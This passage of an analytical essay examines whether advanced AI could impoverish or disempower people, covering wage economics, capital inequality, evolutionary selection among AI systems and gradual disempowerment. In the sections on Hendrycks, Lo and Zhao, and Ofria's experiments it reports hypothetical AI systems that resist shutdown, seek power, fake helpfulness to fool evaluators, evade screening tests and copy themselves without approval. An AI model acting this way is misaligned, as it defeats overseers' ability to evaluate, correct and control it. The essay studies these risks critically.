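The AI is better at making both goods, but the person gives up only half an A to make each B, so the person has the comparative advantage in B. If there were only one AI, its owner might well use it only to make A and buy B from people.

Now suppose anyone can copy the AI and rent a copy for $1 an hour. An A then costs $0.01 to make and a B costs $0.02, and nobody will pay a person more than that for either. The person makes two Bs an hour, so they earn at most $0.04 an hour. If staying alive costs $0.50 per hour worked, they can't earn enough to survive, even though they are fully employed in the job where they have a comparative advantage. The AI's rent would have to reach $12.50 an hour before the person could live on this work.

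The general rule is

wage ≤ AI rent × the highest ratio of human to AI output over all tasks.

In the example, the ratio is 1/100 for A and 2/50 for B. The larger ratio sets the wage ceiling, at 0.04 times the cost of renting an AI. The wage reaches this ceiling when people and AI systems both do the task, and stays below it if more people already do the task than buyers want. The rule assumes that buyers don't care whether a person or an AI made the thing (the two are "perfect substitutes"), that markets are competitive, and that nothing else the work requires is scarce.

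Four cents buys four As or two Bs. Before AI, the person working alone could have made one A or two Bs. Measured in those two goods, nobody is worse off, and anyone who prefers As can get four times as many, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts. The problem comes entirely from assuming that subsistence costs 50 cents an hour. If that meant 25 Bs an hour, the person couldn't have survived before AI either. The example ends badly only if people need something that AI can't make cheaply, such as land or energy, and AI owners want it too. In that case, a higher AI rent lets the worker survive only if the price of land doesn't rise with it.

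Trade with people also has to justify the time spent supervising them. If supervising a person for an hour takes more than 2.4 minutes of an AI's time, the supervision costs more than the person's work is worth, and the AI's owner wouldn't take the person on even for free. Raising the AI's rent doesn't help, because the cost of supervision rises with it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the optimists, argues more broadly that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail so far from the world it describes. People could still trade with one another if they had somewhere to do it.

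### An economy that would not miss its workers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies the same logic to a whole economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power ("compute"). In the long run, a worker then earns at most the cost of the compute needed to replicate the hardest thing that worker does, which is the rule above expressed in terms of compute.

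He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. Producing energy and food are probably bottlenecks, while the arts, hospitality and (he suggests) academic economics may be supplementary. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If only people did some of that work, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew with the supply of compute, and the economy would soon gain more by using AI there too. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, even though it favours specialisation, because Ricardo's original theory of trade never required both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative prices.

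Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo assumes a human brain is equivalent to between 10^15 and 10^18 computations a second, and cites an estimate that the economy might one day have 10^54. Eight billion brains at the top of that range come to about 10^28, a negligible fraction of the total. But pay could still be high. If the economy grew a thousandfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total pay would be almost 17 times what it is now.

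Restrepo proves that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If some of them separated from the AI economy and went on producing exactly as before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already puts everyone where they add most, so they must earn at least as much by staying in it. The proof doesn't cover individuals, and some could lose badly. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better programs, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with their skills could do.

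It also fails once production needs other finite resources, because the people behind the fence must then compete with everyone outside it to buy land and energy. Restrepo doesn't expect this to matter much, because AI would help expand the supply of both and the total of wages and land rents would rise anyway. But that total can rise while wages fall, so the second reason is reassuring mainly for people who own land.

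### Whether computing power stays scarce

The best-known case for optimism is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which the economics writer Noah Smith posted on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and republished with clarifications in 2026. Smith grants that AI may get better than people at everything. But AI needs compute and people don't, so as long as compute is limited, its owners must choose what to use it for.

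In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human sees the patient. The general rule gives the same result. The human is a fifth as productive as the AI at medicine, so when the compute rents for $2,000, her pay can be at most $400, which is more than the $200 her work is worth.

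Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for the argument to matter. Smith replied that no amount of abundance defeats it, because a society made rich by AI would want ever more from it and would keep bidding up its best uses. This overstates the case, because the rent on compute depends on the least valuable job that AI still does. Once there is enough compute for all the engineering worth $2,000, the next unit goes to something worth less, and eventually to medicine. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of compute falls as it becomes more plentiful and settles at a fixed level above zero. It can rise again if AI also does research that makes the whole economy more productive, and his equations imply that wages would rise with it. Scarce compute is therefore enough to keep wages above zero, but whether people could live on those wages depends on the quantities involved.

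Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once, or billions using efficient open models. Agents don't sleep, so 171 million of them would work as many hours as roughly 700 million full-time workers. That would be a large addition to a world workforce of several billion, but not yet enough to overwhelm it. But Epoch also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. One enthusiastic newsletter, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), put the cost of using that model as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour. At Epoch's rate of decline, the same performance would cost about 46 cents an hour a year later and less than four cents the year after. Prices would stop falling if demand outran the supply of chips, which Smith expects but which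 hasn't happened so far.

### Land, energy and the horses

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shares Smith's economics and comes to a gloomier conclusion. He starts from a standard textbook formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. AGI amounts to a huge increase in L, since AI systems are now workers too, and a larger L lowers the wage. More capital and better technology raise it.

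If production needs only labour and capital, a and b add up to 1, and increasing both in the same proportion leaves the wage unchanged. If production also needs land, which is fixed in supply, a and b add up to less than 1 and the wage falls. If land and other natural resources account for 5 per cent, a + b = 0.95, and multiplying both labour and capital by a million halves the wage. Only a doubling of technology is needed to offset this. On these numbers the downward pressure on wages is weak, and Barnett accepts that wages may well rise for years after AGI arrives.

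He expects it to dominate eventually because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers and machines to the same land lowers wages. For most of history, growing populations kept ordinary people near subsistence in the same way, which economists call Malthusian after Thomas Malthus. Wages had a floor then, because if they fell too low, people died, labour became scarce and pay recovered. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running an AI, which may be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

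Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He makes clear that these are guesses, and they can't be derived from the formula. He doesn't predict mass starvation, since people may have other income. Korinek and Stiglitz raised the same prospect in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, where they speculated about a "Malthusian destiny" for humanity once machines become more intelligent than people, and about how to avoid it. In their models, under plausible conditions, a government can tax the gains without distorting the economy and compensate those who would otherwise lose, even when machines come to dominate human labour.

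People who doubt that comparative advantage will protect workers usually bring up horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed when motor vehicles arrived. According to Smith, this happened even though their food was getting cheaper, because they also took up city land and human time and care, which were worth more in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep some horses for pleasure, and may likewise still pay one another for sport and company. Nothing in economics guarantees that there will be enough such jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay above any given level.

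The comparison between horses and human workers is inexact. A horse's owner received its wage and decided whether it was worth feeding, whereas in most places nobody else decides whether a person gets to eat. Unlike horses, people can also own land and shares, and can vote to tax the machines that replace them. So the history of horses shows that comparative advantage doesn't protect a worker who has no property or vote. Whether people would keep theirs once nobody needs their labour is a separate question.

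Markets have sent resources away from hungry people before. Smith mentions the cultivation of cash crops in India, which historians think worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century. The 2008 book on global catastrophic risks includes that famine among its past examples. Smith fears something similar if making more compute requires only energy, because AI owners could then bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He thinks this is unlikely, since chip factories have many other constraints and governments would probably step in. But in 2026 he described his post as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres may use. He and Barnett therefore agree that the danger comes from limited land and energy, and disagree mostly about how soon and how severely those limits would matter.

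### Work that buyers want from a person

Buyers often care who does the work, but the argument so far assumes they don't. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas begins with Starbucks, which spent years automating its shops, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. He expects a growing "relational sector", in which a human being is part of what the customer pays for, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts.

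Imas's argument is about what people buy as they get richer. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2 per cent are. Farms now produce far more, but people can eat only so much, so their spending shifted to other things. Imas cites a 2021 study in *Econometrica* that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changing prices. If AI makes manufactured goods nearly free, he expects people to spend the money they save on whatever machines still can't provide.

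He also has experimental evidence that people value human origin in itself. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, telling them how much AI had been involved and how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent, but of AI-made work by only 21 per cent. Bidders seem to have felt that an AI could remake anything it had made. The result concerns exclusive art prints, so it is weak evidence that people would pay more for a human nurse.

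Restrepo is sceptical about the "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and an AI doctor that diagnoses sick children better than any person could. Few parents would turn that doctor down. If enough compute can make up for the absence of a human, wages in these jobs also have a ceiling, though a higher one. The ceiling doesn't apply where people specifically want a human, as with a football match between people or a visit from a friend, because no amount of compute can provide that.

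How many people could live on such work depends on who the customers are. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas whether people serving people could be a large part of an economy in which machines do everything else. A small part would be enough if the economy is rich enough and money still buys land and food. But if nearly all income goes to a few owners of machines, everyone else's living depends on how many tutors, cooks and musicians those owners choose to hire. Imas claims only that labour's share won't shrink to nothing. He adds that his reasoning works best for rich countries and that the prospect is more worrying for poorer ones, which have grown by making standard goods for export.

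### Living on capital

People can also live without working if they own something. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income and the others would soar. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so the argument also supports their business. But the economics are ordinary, since a pensioner who owns a share in the robot factories doesn't depend on wages.

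In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider who has such a share by revisiting the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates across generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra piece earned less, and workers with more tools earned more. Capital has therefore taken only 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries. Once machines can use the tools, more capital no longer makes workers scarce, and capital's share of income can rise towards 100 per cent.

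What people own at that point matters far more than what they can do. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For income in the United States before taxes and benefits, Trammell and Patel give 0.42. The figure is 0.75 for wealth and appears to be well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and about 42 per cent owned no shares as of 2022. Much of what poorer households own is ordinary housing, which is of little use for making robots. Since 2000, private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, have grown from 8 to 19 per cent of American corporate capital.

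Income gaps between countries would widen as well. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labour and could import machines for it to use. They would lose that advantage once labour stopped being useful. Natural resources wouldn't replace it for a long time, since they account for only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners often own them.

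Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Taxing would be easier because there would be no need to reward hard work, but harder because robot factories that need no local workers can move anywhere, including international waters. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) points out that this argument involves many factors, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much investment returns differ and who ultimately pays a tax. Inequality would stay extreme forever only if several of these factors favoured it.

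But extreme inequality doesn't necessarily mean poverty. If capital earned 30 per cent a year in a booming automated economy, someone with $50,000 in savings would receive $15,000 a year, while someone with $1 billion would receive $300 million. The small saver might still eat well despite the enormous gap, but someone with no savings would get no income from capital.

### When people are priced out

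Pricing out, the second test case, happens to a person when

wage + income from property + transfers < the cost of staying alive

where transfers are benefits, charity and help from family. Each term has to go wrong. The wage falls short if AI systems are cheap to run, can do nearly everything, and leave too few customers who insist on a human. Income from property falls short for people who own no land, shares or energy when the change comes, or who sell them too early. Transfers fall short if governments can't tax the owners of AI or don't want to. And the cost of staying alive stays high only if AI takes up land and energy faster than better technology reduces how much of them a person needs.

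Wages, property income or transfers can each keep a person alive, so everyone being priced out is much less likely than wages falling. Even if Barnett's estimate of two in three were right, it would only be the probability that wages fall below the cost of staying alive. Property income and transfers would also have to be too small to fill the gap. But these failures are not independent. The people with no savings are mostly those who live on wages now, and the countries whose exports AI would undercut are also the ones with the least capital to tax. Pricing out would probably start with these people and countries, while world output was rising and most shareholders were richer than ever.

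Transfers are most likely to replace lost wages. Someone who lives on them may live very well, but has gone from being priced out to something close to comfortable dependence. Their income no longer depends on being useful to anyone, and it lasts only as long as whoever controls the machines keeps paying.

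## Whether competition among AI systems would crowd out humans

Economists usually assume that somebody owns the AI systems and decides what they do. Evolutionary arguments are about which systems exist in the first place. Firms and users copy some AI systems and abandon others. If this goes on long enough, most systems will have the traits that got their predecessors copied, even if nobody wanted them. If those traits include a tendency to take resources and influence from people, premise 2 could come true without any firm or government choosing it.

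### Natural selection without genes

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population differ from one another (variation), new members resemble the ones they derive from (inheritance), and some kinds leave more successors than others (differences in fitness). Any population that meets all three evolves by natural selection, even if it has no genes.

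AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection fairly easily. Developers build many different models, and customers adapt them further. New models reuse the data, the methods and sometimes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of older ones. Popular models run in more copies and bring in money to build their successors, while developers retire unpopular ones. Selection doesn't require exact copying or a drive to reproduce. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares this to web browsers. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competitor's product.

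Meeting the three conditions guarantees selection of some kind but leaves its direction open. Wolves and dachshunds are both products of selection.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Firms and armed forces hand more and more decisions to AI agents, because agents are cheaper and anyone who holds back loses to rivals. Supervisors who find no errors for months stop checking.
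2. Many agents with different goals and constraints compete, and they meet Lewontin's conditions.
3. Agents with looser constraints tend to win. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, plus some profitable things that the other can't.
4. Agents also spread if they are hard to switch off, seem more useful than they are, or gain influence over the people who use them.
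5. AI systems increasingly design their own successors, so the intentions of the original human designers matter less with each generation, and a generation may last only minutes.
6. The most influential agents end up selfish, and people lose control of them.

Hendrycks calls this outcome likely in the paper. In lecture slides with the same title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2024) claims more bluntly that advanced AIs "will be selfish".

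Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will swallow them both. An AI system that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed is often selfish in this sense too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. It is easy to agree that AI systems will be selfish under such a broad definition, which also covers threshing machines that replaced farm workers. To argue that people would lose control, Hendrycks needs agents that deceive people, resist being switched off and seek power. He gives reasons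 why such agents might spread, but the broad definition does not support those reasons.

Animals often cooperate, so evolved AI systems might cooperate with people. Hendrycks considers the main biological explanations for cooperation and concludes that each would probably leave humans out. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and people may have little to offer advanced AI systems. Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost to the helper (Hamilton's rule). Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but his argument still holds because AI systems are far more closely related to one another than to people. Group selection favours groups that work well together, and a group of AI systems might work better without human members. Hendrycks also doesn't want to rely on intelligent systems discovering morality, because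 that would require moral truths that reason can find, that are good for humans, and that the systems choose to obey.

His best evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn, which perform far better but which nobody fully understands. So competition has already made developers give up one safety property. This shows that buyers will accept opaque systems, but not that they will end up with treacherous ones.

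The claim that looser constraints win is also weaker than it looks. Hendrycks himself makes it conditional on fines not exceeding the profits from breaking the law. If courts penalize firms heavily enough for what their agents do, law-abiding agents spread instead. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, criticized Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone when he could have built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists often do.

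### Competitive exclusion

AI systems with no nasty traits might still displace people by needing fewer resources. The ecological principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same way can't coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food. Each did well alone, but when they shared a tube, one died out.

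Suppose one species can maintain its population when each litre of water contains at least 3 units of food, while another needs at least 5. The first keeps multiplying until it has reduced the food to 3 units per litre, and the second starves. Pricing out looks much the same, with affordable energy in place of food and AI systems as the species that can manage on less. Moravec relies on this kind of process when he says that species rarely survive superior competitors.

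The analogy with Gause's *Paramecium* experiments fails in several places. Gause also found two species that could live together, because one fed mainly at the bottom of the tube. AI systems need chips and electricity, while people need food and clean water, so they would compete mostly for land and energy. That competition might become large if data centres and solar panels covered much of the world's farmland, but no ecological principle guarantees this, and people, unlike *Paramecium*, can own the land.

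The biggest difference is that AI systems depend on people to make more of them. Wheat also depends on people, and it takes up most of a farmer's land without competing with the farmer. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism, and some mutualisms break down when one partner no longer needs the other.

### Help as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), two financial economists at MIT, have now built the kind of model requested in the blog post. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November, begins with Butler's suggestion that machines will treat people kindly while the machines depend on them. Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would produce such kindness and whether it would last.

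Each individual in their model is an AI "instance", a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share weights and a training recipe form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances ("self-directed") or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as public health work ("aligned"). "Aligned" here refers only to how earnings are used, so a company's perfectly obedient AI system is self-directed if the company spends all the profits on more copies.

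Selection would favour aligned AI instances only if helping humans gave them some benefit that their rivals don't get. Making people healthier or richer isn't enough. A thriving human population can support more AI, but it supports every lineage, including those that contributed nothing, even though only the helpful lineage used resources to help.

In the model, that benefit comes when a fault, an energy crisis or a forced shutdown hits all the instances of a lineage at once, which can happen because they share weights and infrastructure. The probability of this in each cycle is p. Afterwards people restore some instances, choosing an aligned one with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 0.5, people ignore how the systems behaved. If s is 1, they restore all the helpful instances and none of the others.

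In the table, p = 0.02, c = 0.10, targeting is perfect, and the AI systems can't restore themselves at all. The table shows a lineage's size after 50 cycles, one of which brings a failure, relative to a lineage with c = 0 and no losses.

| Aligned share | After 49 normal cycles | Restored after the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.074 |
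| 50% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 |

A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure and then disappears. A wholly aligned one survives the failure intact but falls behind by 10 per cent every cycle. The lineage that does best is 20 per cent aligned, so selection favours only as much alignment as the risk justifies.

The best aligned share in general, which Lo and Zhao call f\*, is

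f\* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

where h_A is how well AI systems can restore themselves, h_H is how well people can restore them, and any result below 0 or above 1 counts as 0 or 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term is what the lineage loses as a reason to align because people sometimes restore self-directed instances by mistake. The last reflects the lineage's ability to rescue itself.

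The share is very sensitive to the last two terms. If people choose correctly 95 per cent of the time instead of always, f\* falls from 20 per cent to about 15. If AI systems can also restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, it falls below 4 per cent. With no self-restoration, selection favours any alignment only if people choose correctly at least 86 per cent of the time. Even if people always choose correctly, the incentive for alignment vanishes once h_A/h_H reaches p/((1 − p)c), which is about 0.2 with these numbers. At that point AI systems are only about a fifth as good as people at repairs and may still depend on them.

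Lo and Zhao describe two ways of reaching that limit. First, a lineage can spend its earnings on its own repair capacity. Once this protects it better than helping people does, selection abruptly switches from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-repair. Second, the AI population can outgrow its helpers. If people can restore only a limited number of instances in total, each instance's share of that help shrinks as the population grows, and the incentive to align disappears permanently provided that AI systems can keep growing without human help.

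### Who does the targeting

Somebody also has to put effort into finding out which systems deserve restoring. If helpful AI then benefits everyone equally, people who never check gain as much as those who do. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good, and public goods tend to be undersupplied because each person would rather someone else did the work. In the model, people who target have slightly fewer descendants than people who don't, so targeting dies out. It can survive if those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people already do it, because a few people can't make alignment advantageous.

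One of the weaker parts of the model is its assumption that careful evaluation is an inherited trait, which would take many generations to disappear. Real people can lose interest in careful evaluation much faster than that. They can also solve the problem faster, by taxing everyone to pay for a regulator, as they do for street lighting. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human responses may depend on institutions that the model leaves out.

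### When some alignment is too little

An aligned share above zero doesn't mean that people are safe. Let β₊ be the benefit to human population growth from aligned AI activity and β₋ the harm from self-directed activity. If AI's influence on people keeps increasing as it becomes more numerous, human numbers hold up in the long run only if

f\* > β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

If aligned activity does people as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share of aligned activity is 50 per cent. Selection in the example favours a share of 20 per cent at best, so aligned activity would have to do more than four times as much good as self-directed activity does harm for people to benefit overall.

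Humans don't necessarily go extinct if alignment falls short of the level that secures their growth. The human population falls to zero if AI can also grow unaided, and faster than people would on their own. AI systems that can't restore themselves at all never drive people to zero, because a shrinking human population leaves these systems more exposed to the next failure, and people can recover once AI numbers crash. Between these two cases, the outcome depends partly on when failures happen. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, and in 52 per cent of them alignment rose far enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. Early failures helped because they slowed AI down while people were still building up their capacity to repair it.

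All this assumes that people help AI systems only after failures, but they might also reward helpful ones in normal times with extra data, hardware or capital. If B is that reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings, selection favours *full* alignment whenever (2s − 1)B ≥ c. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of targeting in place of relatedness. With 95 per cent accuracy and c = 0.10, a reward of just over 11 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, keeping AI wholly dependent on human restoration. Without rewards, the favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 per cent of combinations; with a reward of 20 per cent, it did so in 36.4 per cent. They warn that these figures are not real-world probabilities, since nobody knows the right values. For instance, there is no record of failures from which to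 estimate p.

Other limits, most of which they state themselves, are just as important. The harm and benefit to people are assumptions, with no economic account of where they come from. Most of the results take for granted that AI behaviour adjusts at once to what selection favours. The instances of a lineage also make their choices independently. If they all acted together, a lineage would be wholly aligned or wholly self-directed, and alignment would be harder to sustain. (Lo and Zhao also disclose that ChatGPT and Claude derived several of the mathematical results, which they reviewed.)

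The model also measures only population size. A falling human population could mean violent displacement, pricing out or peaceful succession, and comfortable dependence would count as successful coexistence. The model assumes that the human population would grow without AI, although in many countries people already have too few children to replace themselves. It does establish that dependence on people gives AI systems no reason to help them unless people reward the systems that do, so Butler's hope requires that extra condition.

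### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think this proves very little. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the standard case, blind copying errors produce small variations, offspring inherit only from their parents, and no one directs the process. AI developers, by contrast, redesign whole systems at once, borrow ideas from competitors, and have at least some notion of what a change will do.

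Borrowing from competitors doesn't make a population harmless. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, which has helped them evolve resistance to antibiotics. Foresight is a more important difference. People have bred animals for thousands of years, and Boudry, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, suggests that dogs are the better comparison. Breeders selected them for friendliness and obedience, and AI developers can select for helpfulness and non-aggression. The "fittest" dog is then the one its owner likes best, so even fierce competition between breeders needn't produce vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich draw parallels with nuclear energy and aviation, which are also risky industries.

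In his plain-language essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's stronger claim that "intelligence and survival are decoupled" in AI because it never had to evolve a survival instinct. Boudry doesn't rely on this claim, since selection might still give AI such an instinct later.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a reason to side with LeCun, at least about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection has given animals drives that steer them away from danger, such as the aversion to bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model produces text for someone else and gets its goals from the user's request. It has nothing like hunger, so Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to dominate anyone or even to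 preserve itself.

This is a good argument against the idea that today's chatbots secretly want power. It is a weaker argument against Hendrycks, because the liver fluke in his example presumably has no desires either. If firms keep the systems that are hardest to remove, those systems will become common whether or not they want power.

### Whose dog, and who holds the leash

Selecting AI systems for usefulness to their owners differs from selecting them for human welfare. Breeders of warhorses wanted an animal that was gentle with its rider and dangerous to everyone else. A firm will likewise prefer an AI agent that obeys the firm, but this does not protect the firm's competitors, its former employees or a family bidding against it for land. Aviation is a reassuring precedent partly because a crash kills the airline's own customers, in public. Buyers have much less reason to avoid a harmful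 product when most of the harm falls on strangers or builds up slowly.

Even if the domestication objection succeeds completely, it removes only selfish AI from the argument. Premise 2 can still hold, because perfectly domesticated systems could price other people out on behalf of their owners. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the rewards an owner gives count towards alignment only if they go to systems that benefit people generally.

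The other reply is that domestication lasts only while the breeder controls reproduction. Pigs that escape from farms keep breeding, and no one selects the tamest. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. Boudry thinks the feral scenario is further off than they suggest, but he also stresses how hard it is to get rid of pests and germs that keep evolving. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, so if AI systems did escape,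 it might be very hard to bring them back under control.

Breeders can also lose control without noticing. Rainey (2023) describes experiments by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. Ofria tried to screen mutants in a separate test, but some could detect that they were outside their usual environment, which undermined the screening. When he made random changes to the test to prevent this, mutants evolved to hedge their bets. Rainey stresses that these organisms are far simpler than current AI systems, so the experiment shows only that selection can produce organisms that evade a screening test without being intelligent.

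Lo and Zhao find a similar problem when people let AI systems make fewer copies of themselves if they seem self-directed. A stricter penalty may make things worse if evaluators can't tell real helpfulness from faked helpfulness. In the paper's example, evaluators misjudge one instance in ten, helping people reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent. Real helpfulness is the best strategy if the penalty cuts growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent, while a smaller penalty makes it best to ignore the evaluators. Faking becomes the best strategy when the penalty is above that range, because evaluators sometimes punish honest instances by mistake but never punish fakers.

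### Observations that would favour each side

Friendly AI systems on the market are weak evidence for either side, because people still choose the systems and both sides expect them to choose ones that seem friendly. A few good decades after people gave up control would not prove much either. In one set of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the aligned share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation without controls, but it was falling towards levels between 20 and 48 per cent. It took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels, which is at least three centuries with two training cycles a year. Selection at this pace would be far too slow for the rapid takeover Hendrycks has in mind, which needs AI generations that last minutes or hours.

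The domestication view would gain support if developers could remove an unwanted trait, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown, and it stayed out of later models even when it would have been profitable. It would also gain support if customers left firms whose systems had harmed outsiders. Hendrycks's view would gain support if customers offered two equally capable agents kept choosing the one with looser constraints, or if traits that every developer was trying to remove kept coming back. Growth in the number of AI systems that pay for their own computing power and copy themselves without anyone's approval would be even stronger evidence for his view, because people would no longer be choosing which systems get copied.

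Lo and Zhao's model could best be checked after a large failure that takes down many copies of an AI model at once. Investigators could ask how much of the repair AI systems did themselves, and whether the people who did the rest favored systems that had served the public. If operators restart whichever systems earn the most, s is close to 0.5 for public benefit, and selection creates no incentive for AI systems to provide it.

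## How people could lose power, and what would follow

People could lose resources and influence without anyone intending it, either through selection among AI systems or through existing institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. If AI systems take over the work, that reason disappears, and people could lose their influence even if every AI system obeys its owner.

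Premise 2 needs an argument like gradual disempowerment. Falling wages explain how people could lose resources, but voters in a rich country could respond by taxing the owners of AI. Gradual disempowerment is an account of why they might be unable to do so. It also matters for premise 3, because a loss that people can reverse at the next election is much less serious than one they can't.

### Why institutions have served people

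Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions working in their interest explicitly, when they vote, strike, protest and choose what to buy, and also implicitly, because institutions need them. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because an employer needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy and pay for labour about 60 per cent, so most transactions depend on ordinary people as both buyers and workers.

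States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse orders to shoot.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its believers has usually faded, because ruined communities lose out to others and stop passing it on. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues mention an early and mostly harmless example, "Sydney", the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the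 training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

The implicit mechanism is hard to study because nobody has seen a large modern state that could do without its people, so the case for its importance rests on history and a chain of plausible steps.

### From automated work to weaker voters

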